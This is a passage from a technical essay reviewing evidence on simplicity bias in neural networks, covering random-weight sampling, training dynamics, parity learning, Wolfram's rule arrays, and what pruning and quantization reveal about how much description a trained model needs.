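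*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) argues that researchers should expect such cases by default, and that the bound has little predictive value for them. But a random draw seldom produces one. The 2020 paper shows that outputs at least ten bits below the bound have a combined probability of roughly 0.2% or less, up to a constant factor the theory does not specify.

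The bound also leaves open whether a network has any bias. It implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a bias exists for a perceptron with n inputs and no added constant. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of input patterns for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

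The idea of the proof is to choose the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, with weights of size 1 and 2, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. It then outputs 1 for three of the four input patterns if both weights are positive, two if only the larger is, one if only the smaller is, and none if neither is. Each choice of signs gives a different count, and all the choices are equally likely. With seven inputs, each count has a probability of 1/128. Only one function outputs 1 for no pattern, so it gets all of the 1/128 for that count, while seven functions share the count of one and many more share each count near the middle. Functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s are therefore more probable on average, and they tend to have short formulas.

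A compression score is an imperfect substitute for Kolmogorov complexity because it detects repetition but misses other kinds of order. The digits of π and the center column of rule 30 would both get high scores, although short programs generate them. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence of a short description, but a high score is weak evidence that none exists. The proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large enough for the unknown constants not to matter. They may well matter for a 128-bit string, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that theory does not yet fully explain why the bound works so well for small systems.

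### Weakening the bias

If networks with a simplicity bias also generalize well (do well on inputs outside the training set), some other property of theirs could be responsible. Changing the bias and measuring performance can test this. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a ten-layer network, again with seven yes-or-no inputs. Its neurons used tanh, an operation that smoothly squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1.

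They first separated the network's contribution from that of the data. The network contributes P(f), which they call the prior and estimate from random draws without any data. The data rule out every function that gets a training example wrong. If f is wrong on a fraction ε of all the input patterns, it survives m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, the probability of ending up with f is therefore roughly proportional to

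P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

With 64 examples, the second factor is about 0.04 for a function that is wrong on 5% of patterns and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for one that is wrong on half of them. It is the same for every network, and the prior is the same for every task. Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity, multiplied the two factors and compared the results with networks that they had actually trained. The calculation predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions these networks learned. (Whether training adds a bias of its own is a separate question, though Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that its advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.)

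They then changed the prior by increasing the spread of the random weights from 1 to 8, which weakened the simplicity bias. The larger spread makes a tanh network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs often get unrelated outputs. They trained both versions to zero error on 64 of the 128 patterns, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the chaotic network made far more mistakes. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the network with a spread of 1 typically learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

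The chaotic network still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But a random draw was unlikely to be simple, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. Suppose the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−K/2). A function of complexity 100 would be 2⁴⁰ times less probable than one of complexity 20, but there are 2⁸⁰ times as many of them, so a draw would be about a trillion times more likely to have complexity 100. With a spread of 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in numbers and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely.

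Networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also did worse as the team made them more chaotic. This is good evidence that a simplicity bias matters for generalization, at least in small networks of this type. It is weaker evidence about large language models. The team was studying why networks generalize at all, and they think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that training introduces.

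### The choice of activation function

A neuron's activation function is the operation it applies to its total, such as ReLU or tanh. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared different activation functions in random networks with two inputs. They evaluated each network on a grid of points to produce a greyscale picture of its function, then measured the picture's complexity in three ways, one of which was compression.

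Virtually all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. The number of neurons per layer made no difference. Two common components reduced complexity or kept it stable: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, increased complexity.

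Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. They conclude that simplicity bias is a property of particular designs, and that engineers probably settled on these designs because they work well on real data. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) adds networks whose neurons communicate in pulses to the list of simple designs.

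The team found a similar pattern in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave it random weights, had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (pieces of text) and compressed them to measure their complexity. The sequences were relatively simple, and replacing the standard activation function with tanh or sine made them more complex.

A bias toward simplicity can also keep a network from generalizing. In one task, a network received several whole numbers and had to determine whether dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4 left a remainder of at most half the divisor. Smaller divisors make the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the task only with 10. With 7 and 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers tuned them toward higher complexity.

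### What follows for reducibility

For networks built from standard components, the sampling experiments count against Wolfram's picture of training as a search among mostly complicated programs. Most functions are complicated, but most settings of the weights give simple ones. The crude measure of complexity helps this argument, because a function gets a low compression score only if its outputs visibly repeat, which a short program doesn't guarantee. Rule 30 is a short program, but parts of its pattern look random, and the simplest functions in these samples look nothing like those parts.

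But the functions are too small to test for shortcuts. One forward pass through the network that Valle Pérez and colleagues used takes 1,920 multiplications. A table of its outputs for all 128 input patterns replaces each later pass with a single lookup, and this works equally well for the most complex of the 2^128 functions. The table doubles in size with each added input, so it is useless for a network that takes photographs or text as input, and the experiments don't show whether such a network has any other shortcut.

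These experiments also show only that networks favor functions that are simple compared with the alternatives. A large trained network may still need a very long description. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that random weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a model that behaves almost identically to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. A code based on that probability would need about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per parameter. This can't be the shortest description, since engineers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits. The method also tends to underestimate the probability. Yet even a tenth of that length would be 15 megabytes. The paper also finds that this measure of complexity rises as a language model trains, so random networks are a poor guide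 to how simple trained ones are.

A rule that is simple for a network may also be difficult for a person, and the reverse. A person can state the parity rule, "output 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1", in one sentence, but it is hard for standard networks to learn because changing any single input changes the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on parity and similar rules using transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers' simplicity bias was so strong that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn. Conversely, a smooth function that gives slightly different weights to a thousand inputs may be simple for a ReLU network, but nobody could keep it in mind.

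## Training experiments on what gradient descent learns

The sampling experiments studied networks with random weights, which nobody uses in practice. Training moves the weights to settings that a random draw would almost never hit, so the results might not hold for trained networks. Between 2018 and 2024, several teams tested networks at many points during training and generally found that the networks learn simple functions first and add complexity later.

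### Linear functions and slow waves

A linear classifier amounts to a single neuron and is about the simplest way to sort pictures. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's early progress such a classifier can account for. For one task, they trained a convolutional network to decide whether a CIFAR-10 photograph belonged to the first five of the ten classes or the last five. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples.

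Comparing accuracies would not be enough, because two classifiers can both be right 70% of the time but on different pictures. So the team counted bits of information. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. I(F; Y) is the information that the network's answer gives about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is what it still adds for someone who already has the linear classifier's answer. The difference

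I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. When the network had just caught up with the linear classifier, this part was 80% of the total. For a random classifier of the same accuracy, it was 31%. The 80% is a little generous, because several linear classifiers do about equally well on this task and the team picked the one that agreed best with the network. But tasks with a single best linear classifier gave similar results.

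As training continued, the network became more accurate than the linear classifier but retained what the two had in common. Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer network with small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each small network accounted for most of the large one's success up to some point in training, after which the amount it accounted for leveled off. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. The team could not explain why training goes in this order.

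Early in training, a linear classifier is a shortcut for much of what the network does. It needs 3,072 multiplications for a CIFAR-10 picture, far fewer than a convolutional network. But this shortcut works only until the network outperforms a linear classifier, and nobody would deploy the network before then.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest was ten times as strong as the slowest and learning it would have reduced the error more. This preference for low frequencies is called spectral bias. In the theory that *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives for shallow networks, learning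 time grows with the square of the frequency. By that rule, the 50-cycle wave would take 100 times as long to learn as the 5-cycle one.

Rahaman and colleagues also nudged the trained weights in random directions, which disrupted the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fast waves therefore need finely tuned weights, which make up a small part of the space of possible weights. This fits the finding that random weights rarely produce complicated functions.

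Researchers corrupted the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by adding a wave to them. A high-frequency wave hardly affected the network's best score, because the network learned the true labels before the noise, but a low-frequency wave lowered the score more.

However, more accurate networks are not always smoother. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that training changes that raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

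### Averages before combinations

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) introduced the distributional simplicity bias, the idea that networks learn to use lower-order statistics of their data before higher-order ones. For images, the average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the way two pixels vary together is a second-order one, and higher orders involve three or more pixels at once.

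Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether networks learn simpler statistics first by training image networks on real pictures and checking them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted the pixel values of pictures from one class to match the statistics of another. A Pekinese given the statistics of a goldfish still looks like a dog, only with reddish fur. But between roughly step 16 and step 4,096 of training, the networks tended to assign such pictures to the class whose statistics they had been given, most strongly at step 512.

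In another test, the team generated pictures that matched the averages and pairwise statistics of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, the artificial CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like airplanes or frogs. Networks got better at classifying them early in training and then got worse, as they came to rely on higher-order statistics that these pictures lack.

For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. They tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. The models first improved on this text and then got worse, as the image networks had. Later in training they improved again, because they had learned to infer an unfamiliar text's statistics while reading it. Early in training, a language model therefore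 has an approximate shortcut that takes very little computation, a table of which token tends to follow which. The table stops approximating the model well as the model learns to use more of the context.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions among more than two words. Some words affect a missing word separately, as "Paris" makes "France" more likely. In other cases, two words together favor a third that neither favors alone, which is a three-token interaction. Counting all these combinations in a large body of text is impractical, so the team built transformers that can represent interactions only up to a set number of tokens. With n layers, the limit is 2^(n−1) + 1, so one layer captures pairs, two capture groups of up to three, and three capture groups of up to five. The team trained these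 models on Wikipedia text and used them to generate "clones" of it that contain only the permitted interactions.

They then trained an ordinary four-block transformer to fill in missing words in the real text, and tested it on the clones. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its error was similar on all the clones. The error stopped falling after about 60 passes on the low-order clones but kept falling on the high-order ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives this order of learning as the accepted finding for language models.

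The cause might lie partly in the data, though. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent, either in nature or because of how people collect data. If so, these experiments are stronger evidence that real data are simple than that networks are biased toward simplicity.

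### Gradient descent or architecture

Researchers also disagree about whether the bias comes from gradient descent or from the network's architecture. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly also do well on new data. In that case, almost any method of fitting the data would produce a good network, even trying random weights until some fit.

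Pakman and colleagues describe two earlier tests of whether SGD finds networks that do better on new data than typical networks that fit the training data. The tests gave opposite answers. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network got every training example right, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. But this method is so slow that they used at most 32 examples and two classes. If each draw had an independent, even chance of getting each example right, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion draws. Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more examples and estimated volumes in weight space with a method from molecular simulation. They found that typical well-fitting networks often did as well as the ones SGD finds.

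Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings. To estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time, and it is less likely to accept a change that leads to a combination it currently estimates to be common. Each visit to a combination raises the estimate for it. Once the algorithm visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are in roughly the right proportions.

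The base model had the following test accuracies on MNIST. "Random sampling" is the most common accuracy among settings that fit the training set perfectly, and "full-batch" is gradient descent that uses all the examples at every step.

| Training examples | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

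SGD's advantage fell from 27.4 percentage points with 30 examples to 6.7 with 600. So gradient descent seems to matter most when data are scarce, with the architecture accounting for more of the performance as the data increase.

The trend is less clear than it appears from these two numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the base model's gap fell from 24.6 points to 7.3, then rose to 8.4. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so error rates are a useful comparison. Full-batch gradient descent made 58% as many errors as random sampling with 30 examples and 46% as many with 600, so by this measure its advantage grew. But for SGD the figure rose from 62% to 73%, which fits the paper's conclusion.

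The networks are also far smaller than those in commercial use. The largest has about 152,000 weights, and some of the estimates took more than 600 hours even with only 600 training examples. Pakman and colleagues say they are not trying to model large-scale training. The study measured accuracy, not complexity, so it is only indirect evidence about simplicity. For the case against Wolfram, it matters little which side is right, as long as architecture and training together favor simple functions. But if much of that preference comes from gradient descent, results from random networks are a weaker guide to trained ones.

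### More data make complexity worthwhile

The training data can override this bias. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, recount a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly. A program that reproduces random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, with ten classes to choose from, needs about 166,000 bits, so the networks had learned functions with no short description.

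Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will move to a more complex function. They treat learning as compression and, like Finzi and colleagues, add the length of a model to the length of the data encoded with it. For the labels of N examples, the total is

(length of the model) + N × (average bits per label, given the model)

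Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The complex model is 900 bits longer but saves 0.3 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description after 3,000 examples. If networks behave like ideal compressors, they should switch from the simple model to the complex one at about that point.

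The team tested this by training networks to tell whether a colored digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some noise. Its color was also a clue, but one that could fail on new data. Networks relied on color when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In another setup, each picture had a small watermark from a bank of random patterns, which helped to predict the label once a network had memorized the patterns. These networks relied on shape when they had few examples and moved to the watermarks as the data grew, so more data made them less reliable on pictures from a new source. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

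That figure is impressive, but it follows partly from the method. Marty and colleagues estimate a model's length from how many examples a network needs to learn the feature, so they use one fact about learning speed to predict another. The theory also assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, whereas the real networks switched gradually from one feature to another.

Language models train on trillions of words. If the account holds for them, a feature that saves a millionth of a bit per word is worth learning even if it adds a megabyte (eight million bits) to the description of the model, because it saves ten million bits over ten trillion words. Nobody has tested the account at that scale, and a model's size and training time also limit what it can learn. But the account suggests that networks tend to learn the simplest function that the amount of data justifies, and for a large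 language model that function may be very complex. Consistent with this, Scherlis and Belrose found that their measure of a language model's complexity rises during training.

### Parity

Some rules are short and quick to compute but hard for gradient descent to find. In *Sometimes less is more*, a study from October 2026, Alasdair Paren trained networks on hidden parity rules. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether a particular half of them contains an odd number of 1s. The network has to learn from examples which bits matter.

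With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible strings. Both a transformer and a plain layered network learned the rule from 8,000 examples and then got new strings right. At least 2^57,536 functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them do about as well as guessing on other strings, so this is a strong example of a helpful bias.

With 18 bits and 2,400 examples, the transformer reached 99.3% on the training set but only 53.7% on new strings, barely better than chance. It had fitted the examples with some function other than the rule, even though the rule is far simpler to state. When Paren raised the number of examples to 80,000 without adding training steps, the transformer could not fit the training set. Given ten times as many steps, it learned the rule perfectly, so the data had contained enough information and the obstacle was the speed of training.

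Transformers coped better with wrong labels than the plain networks, which coped better with long strings and could learn a 22-bit rule from 80,000 examples. When Paren added five clues that were each right 60% of the time, transformers often failed to learn a long parity rule that was always right. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, and all the data were artificial.

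Parity functions weaken the inference from "gradient descent favors simple functions" to "trained networks are quick to predict". A parity takes only a few additions to compute once the relevant bits are known. But gradient descent favors functions it can reach by small improvements, and a network that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than chance, so partial progress produces almost no training signal.

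### Does good performance imply simplicity?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the claim that a network must have learned something simple if it does well on new data. Classical learning theory does link simplicity to performance on new data, but it defines simplicity as a property of the whole class of models that a method can choose from. If the class is small enough, a model that fits the training data will probably do about as well on new data, even if every model in the class is very complicated. Modern networks can fit random labels, so their class is too large for these theorems to be useful.

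Researchers have recently argued instead that gradient descent picks a simple model from a huge class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, and that nobody has proved that such simplicity leads to good performance. Some theorems give better guarantees for models that compress well, but these guarantees are strong only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen language, which depends on the problem. In their view, people who say that simple models generalize because of Occam's razor are assuming that the world, or the data people collect from it, suits this particular kind of simplicity.

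This seems right as a point about proof, but it does not show that the assumption is false, and some experiments support it. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a network's simplicity by gradually blending one picture into another, recording how the network's output changes, and fitting a polynomial to the result. The resulting measure, the effective degree, is low if the output changes in a nearly straight line and high if it wiggles. For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 different settings, the effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, so the simpler networks lost less accuracy on new pictures. Penalizing a high degree during training also improved performance on several kinds of task, which is better evidence than a correlation.

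A low degree provides a limited shortcut. If the output along a path closely follows a cubic curve, four forward passes are enough to predict the rest. This has little practical use because it only helps with blends of two known pictures, and few people need to classify those.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

Wolfram's experiments suggest the opposite. Many of them use what he calls a rule array, which resembles a cellular automaton except that each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. The choices of rule correspond to a neural network's weights. To train the array, Wolfram repeatedly changes the rule for one randomly chosen cell and step, keeping each change unless it makes the result worse.

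In one experiment, the two rules were 4 and 146, and the goal was a pattern that starts from one black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps. Rule 4 keeps a lone black cell black, and rule 146 turns it white, so a very simple solution is to use rule 4 everywhere except for a single 146 at the black cell's position when the pattern should end. Random mutation easily found arrays that met the goal, but usually not this one. A few were simple, but most produced complicated patterns that happened to die out at the right time.

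Wolfram also trained an array to compute a step function that takes the values 0 and 1. The position of a black cell gives the input in the top row and the output in the bottom row. After 50,000 mutations the array came close to the right answers, and other runs almost always succeeded too. He saw no "identifiable mechanism" in any of the arrays.

These experiments show that a search can succeed without finding the tidy solution, and the parity results show that gradient descent can also miss a simple rule. Wolfram also built arrays for small logical functions by ordinary engineering. He could follow how they worked, but they were considerably larger than the smallest possible arrays, which looked random. The shortest description of a function may therefore be too hard for people to understand.

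The experiments are weak evidence about modern AI, though, because the systems are tiny and random mutation is not gradient descent. Wolfram also tried a closer analogue of gradient descent, which tests every possible change and makes the best one. On a similar task with a target of 30 steps, starting from a uniform array, this method found a solution that he calls very "mechanical", but it got stuck on the step function. An array made from rule 146 may also be biased toward complexity in a way that a ReLU network is not. The rule produces random-looking patterns on its own, and Teney and colleagues found that the choice of components determines whether random networks are simple or complex.

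Wolfram also trained small conventional networks with gradient descent, and their internal values looked complicated too. But there may still be a shortcut, as with the powers of 3. Researchers have recovered exact mechanisms from a few small trained networks whose weights looked just as disorderly.

Although the interior of a well-trained array is messy, anyone who knows the step function can predict where the array will put its black cell without running it. Prediction is harder for inputs unlike the training examples. When Wolfram started the array from rows with several black cells, the most common result was a blank row, and the next most common were the two values of the step function. Small changes to the starting row could change the result, and he found no simple description of which rows led to which result. He attributes this to irreducibility, but he did not prove that no shortcut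 exists.

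## Pruning and quantization as tests of how much a network needs

Even if training starts with simple functions, the finished network may be very complicated. Engineers test this indirectly when they compress a network so that it uses less memory and computation. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained network, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. If the compressed network still works well, a much shorter description than the original list of weights can specify a function that performs the task.

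Compressing a network successfully puts an upper limit on the length of description it needs, but a failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work. The same is true of the compression scores in the sampling experiments.

The best-known early result is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained small image networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values and trained again. Subnetworks with a fifth of the weights or fewer often matched the full network, but they did worse if they started from new random values. This suggested that a network needs most of its weights to find a good function, not to compute it. Training a large language model several times in this way is impractical, so engineers now usually prune a trained model in one pass, often without retraining.

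### How the methods work

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, but a small weight can matter a lot if its input is usually large. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, describe a common alternative called Wanda. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input on a small sample of text, the calibration data, and removes the lowest-scoring weights first. A weight of 0.1 with an input of typical size 50 scores 5, and a weight of 0.5 with an input of typical size 2 scores 1, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

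Another method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the weights that remain. As Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACE-Compression*, it takes one layer at a time and looks for a matrix W̃ with enough zeros that minimizes

‖WX − W̃X‖²

where W contains the layer's original weights and X its inputs on the calibration data. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5. The method can delete the first weight and raise the second to 0.8, and the output stays the same.

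Unstructured pruning can set any weight to zero. The 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four consecutive weights, which lets some chips run the network faster. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers.

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the method typically divides the weights into groups of 128 and stores a scaling factor for each group. With a factor of 0.02, a weight of 0.093 becomes 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Simple rounding treats each weight separately, while the widely used GPTQ, like SparseGPT, is designed to preserve each layer's output.

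A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Storing a 16-bit scaling factor for every 128 weights adds only an eighth of a gigabyte. The reduction is often smaller in practice because engineers leave some parts of the model unrounded. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found that 4-bit quantization shrank Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 2.8.

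### How far rounding can go

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 800 evaluations to find where quantization starts to reduce performance. It measures how much of a model's above-chance score remains after quantization. For example, on a test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, a model that falls from 75% to 50% retains half of its performance. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models after quantization with GPTQ.

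| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

So at 16 bits per weight these models use at least twice as much space as they need, and the larger ones nearly four times as much. The collapse at 2 bits doesn't prove that 2 bits are too few, because performance also depends on the quantization method. At 3 bits, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model retained 39% of its performance with simple rounding and 88% with a more careful method called SPQR.

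A network's function can also change while its score stays stable. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to 4 bits. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but its most likely next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text. If the changes were independent, even the 8% rate would leave a stretch of 20 tokens unchanged less than one time in five. The rounded model is therefore a poor predictor of exactly what the original will write.

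The same study gives reason to doubt that a network's tolerance of rounding measures its simplicity. Chen and colleagues rounded a copy of the model with random weights. The relative errors in the weights were almost the same as in the trained model, but by the last layer the error in the internal signals was 5.5 times as large. In the trained model, the new error each layer adds tends to point in the opposite direction to the error it inherits, so the two partly cancel, while the random model has almost no cancellation. When the team removed the cancellation from 32 of the trained model's 64 layers, the relative error at the end nearly tripled.

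Yet a short program can regenerate all the random model's weights exactly from the seed of a random-number generator. The random model is therefore far simpler than the trained model by Kolmogorov complexity, even though rounding disturbs the random model's signals more. A small quantized file still shows that a short description exists, but we can't rank networks by simplicity from how well they tolerate rounding.

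### Damage that average scores hide

Pruning does more harm than 4-bit quantization, especially to reasoning. After von Rad and colleagues used the pruning method Wanda to remove half of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 77% to 19%. When the original model was instead quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, it kept almost all of its knowledge score and 87% of its reasoning score.

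They also removed about 10% of the model's weights, all from one region, such as the first half of the layers. Whichever region they chose, the model kept 93% to 97% of its knowledge score but only 10% to 21% of its reasoning score.

This contrast is striking, but I would not take it at face value.

The reasoning score averages three tests. One of them, GPQA-Diamond, offers four options per question, and the original model got a third of its questions right. A model that failed every math problem and guessed on GPQA-Diamond would still keep 25% of the reasoning score, more than any of these pruned models did. They may have stopped producing usable answers, which is different from losing the ability to reason. It is also unclear why removing a tenth of the weights should do more damage than removing half.

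The knowledge score has the opposite problem, because it includes credit for guessing. On MMLU, a broad test with four options per question, removing half the model's weights lowered its score from 61% to 41%. The model kept two-thirds of its original score, but only 43% with the correction that Zhou and colleagues use.

Some of the lost reasoning also reflects the choice of calibration data. When von Rad and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove half of the model's weights, it solved 37% of the GSM8K problems with ordinary web text as calibration data and 55% with math and science questions. So half of the weights can support more reasoning than pruning with the standard web text suggests.

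Multiple-choice knowledge tests can also mislead. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, gave a Qwen3 model the same questions with and without answer options, before and after Wanda pruning removed half of its weights. They looked at questions that the original model got right both ways. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model still picked the right answer from the list but no longer produced it without the options.

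Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". But the pruned model still ranked the first token of the correct answer third, and it picked the right date from a list. In such cases, the correct first token typically ranked third or fourth out of about 152,000.

Wen and colleagues then drew ten random answers to each question instead of taking only the most likely one. Pruning barely changed the share of questions with at least one correct answer, which went from 57.0% to 56.3%, but it reduced accuracy with the most likely answer from 46.9% to 37.8%. Much of the information had therefore survived. This was less true of smaller models, which more often lost the ability to recognize the answer, and of questions in Bengali and Telugu, where extra samples recovered few of the missed answers.

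Cruder pruning can do far more damage. Kodathala and Vunnam report that a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 50.6% of the questions in FreebaseQA, a test of factual recall, but only 1.3% after magnitude pruning removed about 43% of its weights. When another language model set how much to prune from each layer, the Qwen3 model still answered 25.2% correctly at a similar level of pruning.

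Compressed models also need separate safety tests. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much performance a model kept and how well it kept its safety score.

### Common and rare facts

The evidence is mixed on whether compression mainly erases rare facts. If it does, this would suggest that a network has a simple core plus a long list of individual facts.

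Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested compressed models on PopQA, a set of questions grouped by the popularity of their subjects. The models still answered questions about popular subjects most accurately, but they had usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy there than on questions about obscure subjects. For instance, after 5% of the layers were removed, 19% of the correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, compared with 38% to 40% in the other groups. The pattern was less consistent on a second test, Head-to-Tail.

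Ning and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared C-Eval, which covers academic subjects, with RoleEval, which tests less common knowledge about particular characters. Models generally kept more of their C-Eval score than of their RoleEval score, and the gap widened under pruning.

Wu and colleagues varied popularity within one test and compared each popularity group's accuracy before and after compression. Ning and colleagues compared two tests that differ in subject and perhaps in difficulty, so popularity may not explain their gap. The PopQA result is therefore better evidence about rarity, but models answer few of the questions about obscure facts correctly even before compression. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, such as "politician" for a person's occupation, which compression might leave intact.

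Wu and colleagues also found that even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers into wrong ones, at settings where overall accuracy looked fairly stable. The compressed models must therefore have correctly answered many questions that the originals got wrong.

### Overtraining

Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression implies that more training data should lead a network to a more complex function. One might then expect the network to need more bits per weight. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, based on 465 training runs. They modeled the extra error from quantization as

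C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other letters are positive constants. Since a and b came out similar, the error depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls.

They suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more. The formula predicts that, past some point, more training data would make the quantized model worse. This matters because companies often train small models for far longer than is efficient, to get models that are cheap to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, whereas about 20 makes the best use of a fixed training budget.

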